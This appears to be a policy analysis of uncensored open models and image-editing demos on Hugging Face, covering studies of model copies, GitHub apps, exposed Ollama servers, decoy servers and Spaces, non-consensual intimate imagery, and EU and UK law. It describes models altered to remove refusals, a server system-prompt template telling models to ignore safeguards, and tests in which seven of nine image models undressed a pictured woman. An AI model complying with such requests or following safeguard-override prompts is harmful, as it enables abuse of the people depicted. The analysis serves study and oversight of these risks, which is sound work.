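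Sokhansanj chose the largest and most recent model in each family rather than a random sample, and nearly all of the 20 had names that openly described what their makers had done. The test shows that such names are usually accurate. It can't show what share of the 8,608 repositories would comply, particularly among those found through vaguer words.

His definition of unsafe was also broad. The prompts included requests for content that Chinese regulators restrict, such as praise for Taiwan's sovereignty, and many people would not want a model to refuse those. Compliance with directly harmful instructions rose from almost nothing to over 75 percent, but that category had only three prompts.

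### Who wants a model that doesn't refuse?

Security professionals complain that their questions to ordinary models can look like an attacker's, because defending a computer system requires asking how someone would attack it. Penligent, which sells security tools and so has an interest in the matter, argues that such work triggers false alarms. It also warns buyers that they cannot tell from the word "uncensored" what kind of system they are getting.

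Some of the people most worried about these models accept part of this argument. Schwartz told NPR that models without safeguards can help catch criminals, and Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, said police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for altering models, told NPR that a language model is an information tool like a search engine, and that criminals will use it as they use other tools. He objects to a few companies deciding what everyone else may ask. If only the powerful have unrestricted models, he said, they will "lock in power structures forever."

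NCITE (2026) demonstrated uncensored models to members of Congress on April 22. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked one about committing a crime against a member of Congress and said it answered in under three seconds. Andrew Ogles, another Republican on the committee, was struck by how easy most of the tools were to obtain. The demonstration showed that the models would answer, but it was weaker evidence of added danger because it did not show whether the answers were correct or how much of the information was already on the open web.

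CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal from the US Military Academy at West Point, described a pilot test of closed and open models on terrorism-related requests. The results were poor overall, and the altered open models showed an "almost complete absence of guardrails". Alice, which sells AI safety services, claimed in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) that any teenager could now get detailed instructions for making drugs or weapons. Alice acknowledges in its own report that it measured whether models complied but did not check whether their answers were accurate or usable.

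There is some evidence that violent people are interested in uncensored models. NPR reported that the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, had found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used one to research an attack on a building in the United States. This is a single unverified claim, and it doesn't show that the model gave useful help.

In his best reply to the search-engine comparison, Hunter told NPR that some altered models respond to a violent plan with enthusiasm, and he worried about the effect on someone with no other company. A search engine may provide the same facts, but it does not encourage the user. Nobody in the dispute has measured how often altered models do this or whether it changes what people do.

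A model that never refuses can still answer badly, though both sides tend to treat the removal of refusals as the main danger. In *Malla*, two older OpenAI models wrote better malicious code and phishing messages than two uncensored models that anyone could download. Downloadable models have improved a great deal since then, and the International AI Safety Report, cited by NPR, put open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. An uncensored version of a strong new model deserves a monitor's attention before fifty versions of a weak old one, but counting repositories gives them all equal weight.

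Policies based on a model's purpose don't settle how a hub should treat uncensored models. According to the safety report, platforms can restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes. That might cover a model advertised for malware, but the largest group in Lin and colleagues' data was advertised only as uncensored, for no particular use. Lin and colleagues say that uploading any such model breaks Hugging Face's content policy. However, the rules described earlier mostly concern harmful content and its uses, and a model that refuses less often doesn't clearly fall under them.

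Gating these models so that only security researchers could download them would exclude the private users whom Weidmann wants to protect. Sokhansanj suggests giving people models they can adjust to their own values, so that fewer would want one with no limits. That might satisfy a novelist who is tired of refusals, but not someone who wants help with fraud. Weidmann is already working to keep his tool available in case the hubs start removing the models it produces.

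## After the download: tracing use outside the platform

When someone downloads a model from Hugging Face, the company normally records only the request for a file. The model then runs on the user's own computer, which doesn't need an internet connection, so neither Hugging Face nor the developer sees what the user asks for or what the model produces.

A company that runs models for its customers can look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. *Silent Brothers* (2026), a report from the security company SentinelOne's SentinelLABS team, points out that these controls largely disappear once a developer publishes a model's weights. Other people can then build the model into systems the developer will never observe.

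Researchers have therefore looked for traces that users leave elsewhere. Some publish software built on a model, some discuss their tools on forums, and some leave the server running their model open to the internet. A careful criminal would do none of these things, so the evidence comes disproportionately from hobbyists, boasters, and careless users.

### Copies of uncensored models

The AI security company 10a Labs studied what happens to uncensored language models after their makers upload them. The study covered 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, all published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, or about 2.4 copies per original. One account raised this average. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of its 192 models, or more than nine each, while the remaining originals averaged about two.

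Mostly different accounts make these models and copy them. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that produced originals and at least 1,011 that made compressed copies, and only 24 percent of the producers also made copies. Sixty-one percent of producers had published just one model. Copying is much more concentrated, and three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies. The largest of these takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with people asking for models.

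The copies come in several file formats, each suited to different software. Some reach the library of Ollama, a free program that downloads a language model and runs it on the user's computer. Hugging Face does not control that library. If Hugging Face removes the original, every copy elsewhere still works, because each contains all the weights it needs.

10a Labs concludes that removing original models does not meaningfully reduce the supply. That is plausible, but the company did not follow any removed model to count the surviving copies. After it collected its data, one of the three largest copying accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. Those made up 11 percent of all the compressed copies in the study, far more than the removal of a typical producer would eliminate. 10a Labs states that the copied models persist in other copies but gives no figure.

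The evidence for image models is firmer. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found that 63 percent of the adult models that 4chan users shared through an archive site had disappeared from their original hub at least once but were still available.

Acting against the three largest copying accounts would also remove many ordinary models. One of these accounts converts almost any model, and only 364 of its more than 26,000 models were uncensored copies. That is under 2 percent, although 10a Labs gives the share as 6 percent.

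### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub for software that uses uncensored models. From 44,705 candidate projects, it identified 1,643 applications that include such a model, recommend one or use one by default. People were creating about 30 of these a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

The developers of these applications mostly chose models that were easy to install. The instructions for 43 percent of the applications mention Ollama, while 14 percent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models powers 499 applications, or 30 percent, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's presence in Ollama's library. A monitor who looked only at Hugging Face could therefore underestimate how widely people use a model.

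The growth in applications began in mid-2025, several months before a new automated tool raised the number of uncensored models produced each month from about 89 to about 338. 10a Labs infers from this that convenience matters more than the number of models. The timing fits, but people were building more AI software of every kind in 2025. A comparison with applications that use ordinary models would have shown whether the number of applications using uncensored models grew unusually fast.

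In the study, 10a Labs labeled 411 of the applications, or 25 percent, "explicitly malicious", meaning that they were designed for hacking, fraud, making malware, or producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The last category is very broad and could include a program for writing sexual fiction about adults. The hacking category is also ambiguous, because security professionals use many of the same tools as criminals, with their clients' permission.

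The company called the other 1,232 applications ambiguous, meaning people could use them for legitimate or harmful purposes. It had no category for harmless software, even though 16 percent of all applications process documents. The more worrying types it counted included 257 security tools, 92 programs for sexual role-play or stories, and nine dedicated malware generators.

A language model did the classification in a single pass. Nobody checked its decisions against human judgements, so the error rate is unknown. Lin and colleagues classed only 6 percent of the GitHub applications they found as malicious. Much of the gap between the two percentages probably comes from different definitions and samples, so neither is a reliable estimate of how often people misuse these models.

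Even a correct label only describes what a program's author meant it to do. A published malware generator may not work, or nobody may ever run it. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars, an average of seven each, and more than a third of the stars belonged to 109 applications built on one producer's models. The search also excluded private projects and other code-sharing sites. It could not detect people who type harmful requests into an ordinary chat program, which is probably the simplest way to misuse a downloaded model.

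Some applications pass the model on to people who may not know they are using it. 10a Labs found 110 applications that mention a connection to Telegram, a messaging service where users can talk to an uncensored model as a chatbot. In another case, a commercial AI service paid a hobbyist to make an uncensored model. Other accounts then made 73 copies of it, and 77 GitHub projects used either that model or the company's service. The company could in principle monitor requests to its own service, but not what people do with the copies.

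### Forums where people make and trade abusive images

Forum studies come closer to actual harm because many posters are making the images or asking others to make them. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image*, collected 282,154 posts from 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities devoted to AI-generated sexual content. All date from June 9 to November 21, 2025. For ethical reasons, the researchers read only the text, not the images.

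On 4chan, people mainly discussed tools they could run themselves. LoRA adapters came up in 13,834 posts and models in 10,009. Three quarters of requests for tools or other resources were for adapters, models, prompts or the software needed to use them. But Grok, which xAI runs on its own servers, accounted for 12.9 percent of model mentions, slightly more than Stable Diffusion at 11.7 percent.

Reddit users were more likely to promote commercial apps. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 submissions that mentioned at least one of 54 apps for making fake nudes, and two thirds of them included a referral link. Many of these links earned the poster credits in the app. The researchers searched the Reddit data only for commercial apps, so they can't say what share of these users also ran open models. However, the specialised model that 4chan users mentioned most often came up 1,049 times there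 and 18 times on Reddit.

This difference matters for tracing harm to a model. A hub can look for an adapter that a 4chan user names, but a Reddit user who names an app has identified a business, which could be running an open model, a closed one or several of each.

The 4chan users also obtained files from places that hubs don't control. File-sharing services came up in 4,014 posts and model-hosting sites in 1,730. These are keyword counts, so they don't show how many files came from each source, but they suggest that searching the hubs would miss a substantial part of the file sharing.

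Mentions of such resources rose briefly in July and August 2025, and Medeiros and colleagues suggest that Civitai's ban on models of real people had moved some of the sharing to 4chan. Their data can't establish this because the data begin more than two weeks after the ban and don't show how much sharing took place on 4chan before it.

The researchers also looked at how people learn to make the images. Of 71 named users who started posting generated content after taking part in other ways, 40 had previously interacted with someone who taught others. Teaching may have helped them, but people who already planned to start would also be the most likely to ask for advice. More than 95 percent of the posts were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't follow most users.

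Medeiros and colleagues argue that people have an incentive to learn because others almost never fulfil their requests. Only 0.4 percent of requests for an image received one in a direct reply. Cui and colleagues found a rate of 22.6 percent on a different 4chan board in early 2026. They searched the whole thread for an image of the same person, which would find answers posted without a direct reply but could also count images posted for another reason. The real rate on either board is uncertain, but the claim that requests nearly always fail looks too strong.

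### Identifying the model from the image

Over 41 days, Cui and colleagues identified 15,902 abusive images and 8,203 abusive videos (24,105 items in total). To find out which models had made them, they used a commercial detector from Hive, which ranks the models most likely to have produced an image. They accepted the top-ranked model for each image. For each video, they tested five frames and chose the model that ranked first most often.

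The detector attributed 42.4 percent of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family (42.7 percent in the paper's abstract) and 15.3 percent to Flux. It attributed 66.5 percent of the videos to Wan, an open video model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers left out 2,363 images in which someone had altered part of a real photograph, because the detector often mistakes these for ordinary photographs. Apps that remove clothes typically produce this kind of altered image, so the figures don't cover one of the most common kinds of abuse.

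The study also separated famous people from everyone else:

| | Celebrities | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of abusive items | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| Share of requests | 25.3% | 74.7% |
| Fully synthetic images attributed to SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion | 36.4% | 18.2% |
| Videos attributed to Wan | 61.0% | 70.7% |

These figures show a gap in monitoring that looks for likeness models. A hub can find an adapter of a celebrity if the uploader names her, but newer tools can work from a single photograph. A man who wants a fake video of a colleague can give her picture to a general video model, and her name won't appear in any file on a hub. The split between the two groups is approximate, because the classifier was right about 88 of 100 test images and could easily mistake a minor celebrity for a private person.

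The percentages also make the attribution of images to models look more certain than it is. Cui and colleagues chose the detector because earlier research had found it the best at distinguishing AI images from real ones. That finding doesn't establish that it can reliably identify which model made an image, which is a harder task. A detector that can identify only certain models may also attribute an image from another model to the most similar one it can identify.

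The researchers found some support for the attributions in the 4,216 model links that users had shared. Of the linked models, 35.9 percent were based on SDXL and 29.5 percent on Flux, which the researchers took as confirmation that people were using the shared models to make the images. This is weak confirmation, because SDXL and Flux are popular bases for all kinds of image models.

Even if the detector is right, it identifies only a family of models. Stable Diffusion has tens of thousands of derivatives, and the detector can't determine which one made a picture, which adapter the maker added or where the maker got it. The developer of a base model can still learn from the result that people are abusing its derivatives on a large scale, but the result is much less useful to a hub's moderators.

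Hubs may learn more from the people posting. Sixty-one named users posted 4,981 of the abusive items, about a fifth of the total, and one user posted 780. Seventeen gave others practical advice about generating images. If such a user also publishes models under the same name, a hub could connect the two accounts, but most posts on the board are anonymous.

### Servers left open to the internet

Researchers can also find open models running on other people's machines. Ollama, the program that supplies many uncensored models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but some common ways of installing it open it to the whole internet without a password. Anyone who finds such a server can list its models.

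Two teams have scanned the internet for these servers over long periods. SentinelOne's researchers worked with Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned every day for a year, except for three days when collection failed.

| | SentinelLABS and Censys | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of study | 293 days | 365 days |
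| Addresses that responded | 175,108 | 152,137 |
| Seen only once, or on only one day | 36% | 26% |
| Most common model families | Llama, Qwen2, Gemma 2 | Llama, Qwen2, Gemma 3 |

A count of addresses is not a count of computers or people, because cloud companies reuse addresses and one server can appear under several over a year. On the last day of their scan, Xu and colleagues found 16,059 open servers, about a tenth of their total for the year but 53 percent more than on the first day.

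Nearly all the most common models were ordinary ones. The most widespread, a tiny 271-megabyte model that made up 8 percent of the observations, would be little help to a criminal. But Xu and colleagues recorded 26,087 different model names, and uncensored models could be among the thousands of rare ones. Totals by model family don't show them either, because an uncensored version of Llama still counts as Llama.

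SentinelLABS looked for more direct evidence in system prompts, the standing instructions that a server gives its model. At least 201 servers, or about one in 870, used a standard template telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number may be higher because the researchers could read only the prompts that servers made visible. The template shows that somebody wanted fewer refusals, but not why or whether the model complied.

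Reuters reported that the scan revealed the scale of "potentially illicit" uses, including hacking, fraud, hate speech and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. People could use the servers for these purposes, but the published findings don't show how many did. Similarly, almost half the servers had models that could operate other software, which makes the servers more useful to an intruder but isn't evidence of their owners' intentions. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, an earlier look at open servers, cited anecdotal cases of misuse.

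Xu and colleagues deliberately sent the models no requests and collected only the lists of models and the software version. This was the right choice, since the servers belonged to strangers, but it means that a fraudster's server and a student's would look identical if both held the same model.

### Decoys that record what visitors want

In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) recorded requests instead of models. They set up four decoy servers that imitated Ollama but had no language model behind them. The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses in the 84 days from June 29 to September 20, 2026.

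About 79 percent of the requests were only for information about the server and its models. Visitors who sent text to a model mostly asked it to do simple sums or repeat a phrase, probably to check that it worked. Only 19 requests were for clearly harmful content, such as instructions for making illegal drugs.

The visitors showed more interest in uncensored models than this suggests. They asked the decoys to download models 3,832 times, and 501 of those requests were for models altered to remove their refusals. All 3,832 requests came from 45 addresses, so a few automated programs could account for most of them.

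The 19 harmful requests are a poor measure of how often people misuse open models. The decoys gave simple, often fixed answers, and a visitor who noticed would have had no reason to continue. People with a suitable computer don't need a stranger's server. At most, the experiment suggests that the majority of traffic reaching exposed servers comes from people or programs looking for usable ones.

The download requests also make the scan results harder to interpret. If a visitor can install an uncensored model on a server that has no password, finding such a model there doesn't show that the owner chose it. Someone else may be using the owner's hardware and electricity without permission. The owner can also be hard to find. SentinelLABS could not determine the type of network for 19 percent of the servers.

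### From a crime back to a model

None of these studies connects a particular crime to a particular downloaded file. That would require evidence that a model produced the harmful material, which model it was, and where the offender got it. The forum images are good evidence that a model was used, but only rough evidence of which one. The GitHub projects and open servers often show the model's name, but they don't show that a crime took place.

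The clearest case of harmful output being traced to an open model is still GPT-4chan, and the link depended on Kilcher announcing what he had done. The evidence for the attack research claimed in a pro-ISIS chat room is also the user's word. Most offenders have good reason to say nothing, and those who admit to using a model may be boasting or selling something.

Misuse of closed models is better documented because the companies that run them can examine customers' requests. According to SentinelLABS, these companies have reported criminals and state-backed groups using their services for spam, phishing and disinformation. No company has equivalent records for models that run on private computers, so even if published cases name closed models more often, that would not show that criminals prefer them.

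Text is harder to trace than images. A fraudulent letter rarely contains anything that reveals which model wrote it, and several unrelated models could produce almost the same wording. An offender may also edit the letter or combine text from two models.

The best evidence would probably come from the offender's computer. Police who seized it could compare the model files with those on a hub and look for saved requests. A matching hash would identify the file but not its source, since copies on mirror sites would have the same hash. Hugging Face's download logs might help if the offender got the file there, but not if it came from a friend or a file-sharing service. If the software had saved no requests, the police would know that the offender had the model, but not whether the model had written the letter.

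## Hugging Face Spaces: watching use that happens on the platform

Unlike a downloaded model, a Space usually runs on Hugging Face's own machines, so the company could check what visitors ask for and what they receive. It can see less of this in some Spaces, such as static web pages that run a small model in the visitor's own browser, or Spaces that pass requests to another company's service, which may have its own filters. Responsibility is also divided, because one person may have trained the model and another written the Space, while Hugging Face supplies the hardware.

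In a study AI Forensics published on July 28, 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin investigated whether anyone was using this opportunity to prevent NCII. They checked the code of popular Spaces for filters, tested the models behind image editors, and set up decoy Spaces to record what visitors asked for.

### Almost no filters in the code

On June 25, 2026, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and examined those that produce images or video. There were nearly 500 of these, according to a letter that Senator Maggie Hassan later sent to Hugging Face (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026). The researchers gave each Space's source code to a language model, GLM-5.2, and asked whether the author had included any moderation.

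About 3 percent of the Spaces, roughly 15, checked the pictures they produced, and none checked the visitor's instructions or uploaded photograph. Most of those that checked used the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion, which examines a finished picture and returns an error if it looks sexually explicit. It can't detect whether the person shown is real or has consented.

The audit covered only the Spaces' own code, so it could have missed filters elsewhere. Some versions of Diffusers, the image-generation library, load Stable Diffusion's safety checker by default, so a Space could use it without mentioning it in its code. An outside service could refuse the request, or the model's developer could have kept explicit pictures out of the training data. The audit therefore shows only that people who build Spaces rarely add filters themselves. Bouchaud and Semenzin summarise this as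 a near absence of safeguards on Spaces, which is more than the code alone can support.

They also give no error rate for GLM-5.2's reading of the code, though they acknowledge that it may have made mistakes. Even if it missed as many filters as it found, the share of Spaces with a visible filter would only rise from 3 to 6 percent. A more important limit is that many of the audited Spaces may be unable to edit a photograph of a real person, and some of the 97 percent without a visible filter would be of no use for making NCII.

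### Seven of nine image editors complied

A missing filter matters little if the model behind a Space can't produce the harmful picture, so Bouchaud and Semenzin identified the models that powered the image-editing Spaces at the top of Hugging Face's default ranking. They gave each model the same AI-generated picture of a woman and the same short, plain instruction to undress her. Seven of the nine models complied.

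This fills part of the gap left by the audit, since neither training nor any built-in filter stopped those seven models. Seven is also a minimum, because the researchers tried only one instruction and didn't disguise it. They don't explain why the other two models failed to comply. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, contrasted the result with Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which refuse this kind of request, but the study tested neither.

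Some accounts describe the test slightly wrongly. Hassan's letter, citing the magazine WIRED, refers to seven of nine Spaces, but Bouchaud and Semenzin describe prompting the models, and a Space can add a filter around its model. The difference is probably small because few authors add one. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, called the nine the most used tools of their kind, but the researchers chose them by Hugging Face's "relevance" ranking, which doesn't measure use, though it determines what a visitor sees first.

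Some Spaces are easier to judge because their authors openly advertise undressing. The researchers also found posts on Hugging Face that compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved the person's face. Staff can apply the existing rules to a description or post without testing a model or filtering anyone's requests, but this doesn't work for general-purpose editors.

### What visitors asked the decoys for

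No public collection of requests to Spaces existed, so Bouchaud and Semenzin made one. They set up ordinary-looking image-editing Spaces with no sexual branding. The Spaces recorded what visitors submitted and returned an error message instead of generating a picture.

In one week, the researchers collected 1,081 unique requests in 33 languages. They classified them with Gemma 4, a Google model that interprets text and images, so that staff would have fewer to review. They checked a subset by hand but published no accuracy figure. The last column of the table is calculated from their percentages.

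| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100% | 1,081 |
| Sexual requests | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Requests to undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Those in which the person was a woman | 95% of the 655 | 622 |
| Sexual requests that targeted a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

About three in five requests were therefore attempts to undress or sexualise somebody in a picture. The roughly 53 requests involving minors are alarming for a handful of unadvertised demos in a single week, even if the classifier mislabelled some of them.

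Only 3.6 percent of the requests concerned a recognisable person, an even smaller share than Cui and colleagues found on 4chan.

Bouchaud and Semenzin say it is unclear how many of the people in the uploaded pictures were real, because some of the pictures may have been AI-generated. In their notes on ethics, however, they call it highly likely that the users were trying to make non-consensual content of a real person. That is a reasonable guess about many users, but the requests don't reliably show whether the person pictured had consented, and some users may have uploaded an invented character or a picture of themselves.

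### Is 73 percent a lower bound?

Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the 73 percent as a lower bound because they didn't present their Spaces as sexual tools. A Space that advertised undressing would presumably attract a higher share. The decoys also warned visitors not to submit personal information or content they had no rights to, which may have deterred some people.

But this makes 73 percent a lower bound only for Spaces that advertise sexual uses. It may be too high for an ordinary image-editing Space. The best-known services refuse requests to undress someone, so people who want that have more reason to try an unfamiliar demo than people who want to remove a background, which they can do almost anywhere. A determined visitor could also reword and resend a request when the decoy returned an error, adding to the total each time.

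Removing duplicates could have had a similar effect. If the researchers compared only the wording of requests, a hundred people who typed "remove background" would count once, while long, detailed sexual requests would rarely match each other. The study doesn't give the number of requests before this step, so readers can't calculate how large the effect was.

To protect visitors' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts, internet addresses or device identifiers, so they can't say how many people sent the 1,081 requests. The 33 languages make it unlikely that one or two people were responsible, but a few dozen persistent visitors could have sent a large part of the total. The researchers say they can't identify any user from their data, but the people in the uploaded photographs could still be identified by their faces.

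The decoy servers that Elzer and colleagues ran received hardly any clearly harmful requests, but they mostly attracted people or programs looking for usable servers. The AI Forensics experiment is much better evidence of what people want, because a visitor to a Space has to choose a picture and type an instruction. It supports the claim that attempts to make NCII are common on unbranded image editors, but it doesn't show that 73 percent of requests to Hugging Face's image editors are sexual. Hugging Face could find the real share by sampling requests with users' identities removed.

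### Could Hugging Face filter the requests?

AI Forensics wants Hugging Face to filter prompts and scan outputs, according to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*. According to Hassan's letter, which again relies on WIRED, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. The company also said, according to the letter, that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

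Monitoring how people use Spaces is technically difficult because a Space can run almost any program its author writes. One Space may have a text box for instructions, while another may have a single button with the instruction already in its code. A generated picture can appear on the page or inside a downloadable file. A filter that Hugging Face built for one of these designs could miss the others.

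Many Spaces nevertheless use the same software. In a technical note, AI Forensics replied that 83 percent of the 55 "most trending" image-editing Spaces run on Gradio, an open-source framework for building AI demos. Gradio gives almost every demo a standard interface that lets other programs operate it, though AI Forensics acknowledges that some Spaces can't be reached this way. On August 5, 2026, AI Forensics announced a prototype, already run on Hugging Face, that tests whether a Space can generate NCII.

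The prototype shows that a program can visit a Space, submit a test request and flag the Space if it complies. That doesn't prove it's feasible to inspect what every visitor sends and receives, which is the much larger job Hugging Face was talking about.

Testing Spaces may be the better measure, because Hugging Face wouldn't have to examine visitors' photographs and could concentrate on the Spaces most people see. If a Space fails, staff could ask its author to add a filter, and could disable the Space if the author refuses. Removing every Space that fails would be much harsher, since seven of the nine leading models complied and most of their other uses are harmless. Authors can change a Space after it passes, so Hugging Face would have to repeat the tests.

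Hugging Face, which has owned Gradio since 2021, could also use it to add filters without rewriting each Space. It could offer authors a ready-made check or switch one on by default for image editors. This wouldn't cover every Space, and an author might turn it off, but it would reach many authors who have never thought about moderation. The objection that filtering is "not technically possible" holds for a filter that catches everything, but it is a poor reason to have none on the most popular image editors.

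The prototype can't detect a Space that makes fake pictures of celebrities without an uploaded photograph. AI Forensics suggests adding a component that recognises celebrities, and notes that 96 percent of the NCII requests it received concerned people who weren't public figures. The 55 trending Spaces are also a tiny fraction of those on the platform. Most of the others don't edit photographs, but less popular image editors may be built differently.

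### The cost of blocking harmless requests

Any filter blocks some legitimate requests. How often this happens depends on the filter and on what visitors usually ask for, so the doubts about the 73 percent matter here too. Suppose a share *p* of requests is abusive, the filter catches a share *s* of those, and it wrongly blocks a share *f* of the others. The share of blocked requests that really were abusive is then:

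*s* · *p* / (*s* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*))

A hypothetical filter catches 95 percent of abusive requests and wrongly blocks 5 percent of the rest. If 61 percent of requests are abusive, roughly the share the decoys recorded, about 97 percent of the blocked requests would be abusive. If only 2 percent are abusive, that figure falls to 28 percent, and most of the people blocked would have done nothing wrong.

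Even so, the second case isn't a strong argument against filtering this kind of request. The filter would wrongly block about one user in twenty, who could reword the request or use another tool, while each abusive request it caught could have produced a fake nude of somebody. That trade seems worth making for an ordinary photo editor, although such an inaccurate filter would annoy users. Its designers would also need to check whether it blocked swimwear, medical photographs or paintings more often than other pictures.

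The 5 percent is an assumption. Wang and colleagues tested safety mechanisms only on harmful requests, so their results can't provide a measured figure to replace it.

Hugging Face would also have to decide what to block. Its rules prohibit sexual content made without consent, but not all sexual content involving adults. In the decoy experiment, about 134 sexual requests didn't seek to undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. A filter for anything sexual would have blocked these too, though the rules may allow some of them. A narrower filter that blocked only requests to undress people in realistic photographs would fit the rules better. It would still stop people from editing their own pictures this way, because a Space can't easily check who is in a photograph.

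### Hassan's letter and the European response

Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, on July 30, two days after AI Forensics published its findings. She asked him to reply by August 20. Her questions included:

- what review Hugging Face carried out before a Space became public, and how it dealt with prompts that broke its rules
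- how many Spaces it had identified as able to generate NCII, and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against
- whether it had tried the platform-wide filtering it called impossible, and what had prevented it
- how it divided responsibility for preventing misuse between itself, the author of the Space, the developer of the model and any outside service
- how a person could report that someone had used a tool on the platform to make intimate images of them

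The answers would fill several gaps in what outsiders know, particularly the numbers. The last question matters most to victims. One senator can't compel a reply by letter, and neither Hassan nor Hugging Face appears to have published one. There is no clear public evidence that Hugging Face has adopted AI Forensics' prototype or a similar system, so its acknowledgment of a "gap" is the only change in its position that outsiders can point to.

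Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, announced on July 29 that she had referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the portal where the public reports illegal online content to the authorities, according to Le Club des Juristes' *Hugging Face : la Haute-commissaire à l’enfance saisit la Commission européenne*. Blick's *Après Grok, Hugging Face visé pour ses dérives sur l'IA* reported that El Haïry compared the case with Grok, xAI's chatbot. She had also referred Grok to the Commission, which opened an investigation.

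The comparison is only partly apt. In both cases the pictures are made on a company's machines, so someone can intervene. But xAI built Grok, ran it and set its rules, while a Space may involve three or four parties, each of whom can say the others are responsible.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said Brussels was ready to take "necessary and appropriate" measures, according to *Hugging Face: EU will gegen «Entkleidungs-KI» vorgehen* in the Swiss magazine Persönlich. New powers over companies that provide AI models were about to take effect under the EU's AI Act, but they don't by themselves settle what a company must do about models that other people upload to its site.

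### What EU law requires of a host

The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require Hugging Face to search every Space for abuse. Article 8 prevents EU countries from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or actively look for signs of illegal activity. Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for illegal content its users store unless it knows about the content and fails to act quickly.

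A host acquires that knowledge mainly through notices. Article 16 requires hosts to let anyone report illegal content electronically. A notice gives the host knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A woman who reports a fake nude of herself in a Space's public gallery and gives its address should therefore get a decision. Her notice wouldn't oblige Hugging Face to look for similar pictures elsewhere.

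These rules are hard to apply to a Space that generates a picture, sends it to the visitor and deletes it. The victim has no stored image to report, so any notice would have to be about the Space itself. The Act's definition of illegal content includes information connected with an illegal service, which might cover a Space that only undresses people in photos. It is much less clear that the definition covers a general photo editor that someone has misused.

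The ban on general monitoring duties limits what governments can demand, but a host is free to do more. Under Article 7, a host doesn't lose its protection merely because it searches for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. Hugging Face could therefore run a system like AI Forensics' prototype without losing that protection. It would have to act on any illegal content it found, though, and under Article 18 it must inform the authorities if it learns of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Requests about a real child could fall under that duty.

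The AI Act's ban on nudifying systems, due in December, covers the tools directly. As Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it, the ban applies to AI systems on the EU market, and a working demo that anyone can open in a browser looks much more like a system than a file of weights does. Stan argued that the ban would miss its target because the tools that do the undressing are on Hugging Face and needn't be apps. That concern is fair for downloadable weights but less so for Spaces.

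For ordinary image editors, the ban's provision on missing safeguards may matter most. An author who publishes a capable editor with no filter could be in breach without mentioning nudity. An open-source licence wouldn't help, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply to prohibited practices.

The Space's creator is the most obvious target for a regulator, having built the system and offered it to the public. Hugging Face's own position is less certain. A regulator could argue that the company also makes the system available, because it runs the hardware and decides which Spaces to show first. Hugging Face could reply that it only hosts what users create, and the AI Act leaves the Digital Services Act's liability rules in place. At a minimum, a well-founded notice about a banned Space should oblige the company to act. It isn't yet clear whether it would have to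 find such Spaces itself.

Another EU law, a 2024 directive on violence against women, requires member states to make it a crime to produce or alter sexual material of this kind and then make it available to the public. The directive would not cover someone who used a Space to make a fake nude and kept it private, although national law may go further.

### British rules and the problem of testing

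The UK has fewer restrictions on requiring hosts to look for illegal content. Its Online Safety Act 2023 requires services on which users share content with each other to assess the risk of illegal material and take proportionate steps to reduce it. In an open letter in November 2024, the regulator Ofcom said that the Act covers services where users create their own AI chatbots and make them available to others. Spaces are also built by some users for others to use, so Hugging Face might have to assess how people could misuse image editors. But Ofcom's letter was about chatbots and doesn't settle whether the Act covers every demo.

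The UK has also taken steps to ban nudifying apps, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Separately, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create, or ask someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. This puts the legal risk on the person typing the request and doesn't require the host to read it.

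Testers also risk breaking the law if they check whether a model will make sexual images of children. AI Forensics could ask nine models to undress the adult in an artificial picture, but the same test with a picture of a child could have produced an illegal image. In the United States, generating such material is illegal whatever the purpose, according to MIT IMES's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. Making an indecent image of a child has long been an offence in Britain too, which left testers there with much the same problem.

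In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise bodies such as AI developers and child-protection charities to test whether models can produce this material. Without authorisation, hub staff and outside researchers couldn't safely run such a test. The amendment wouldn't require a hub to have its models tested.

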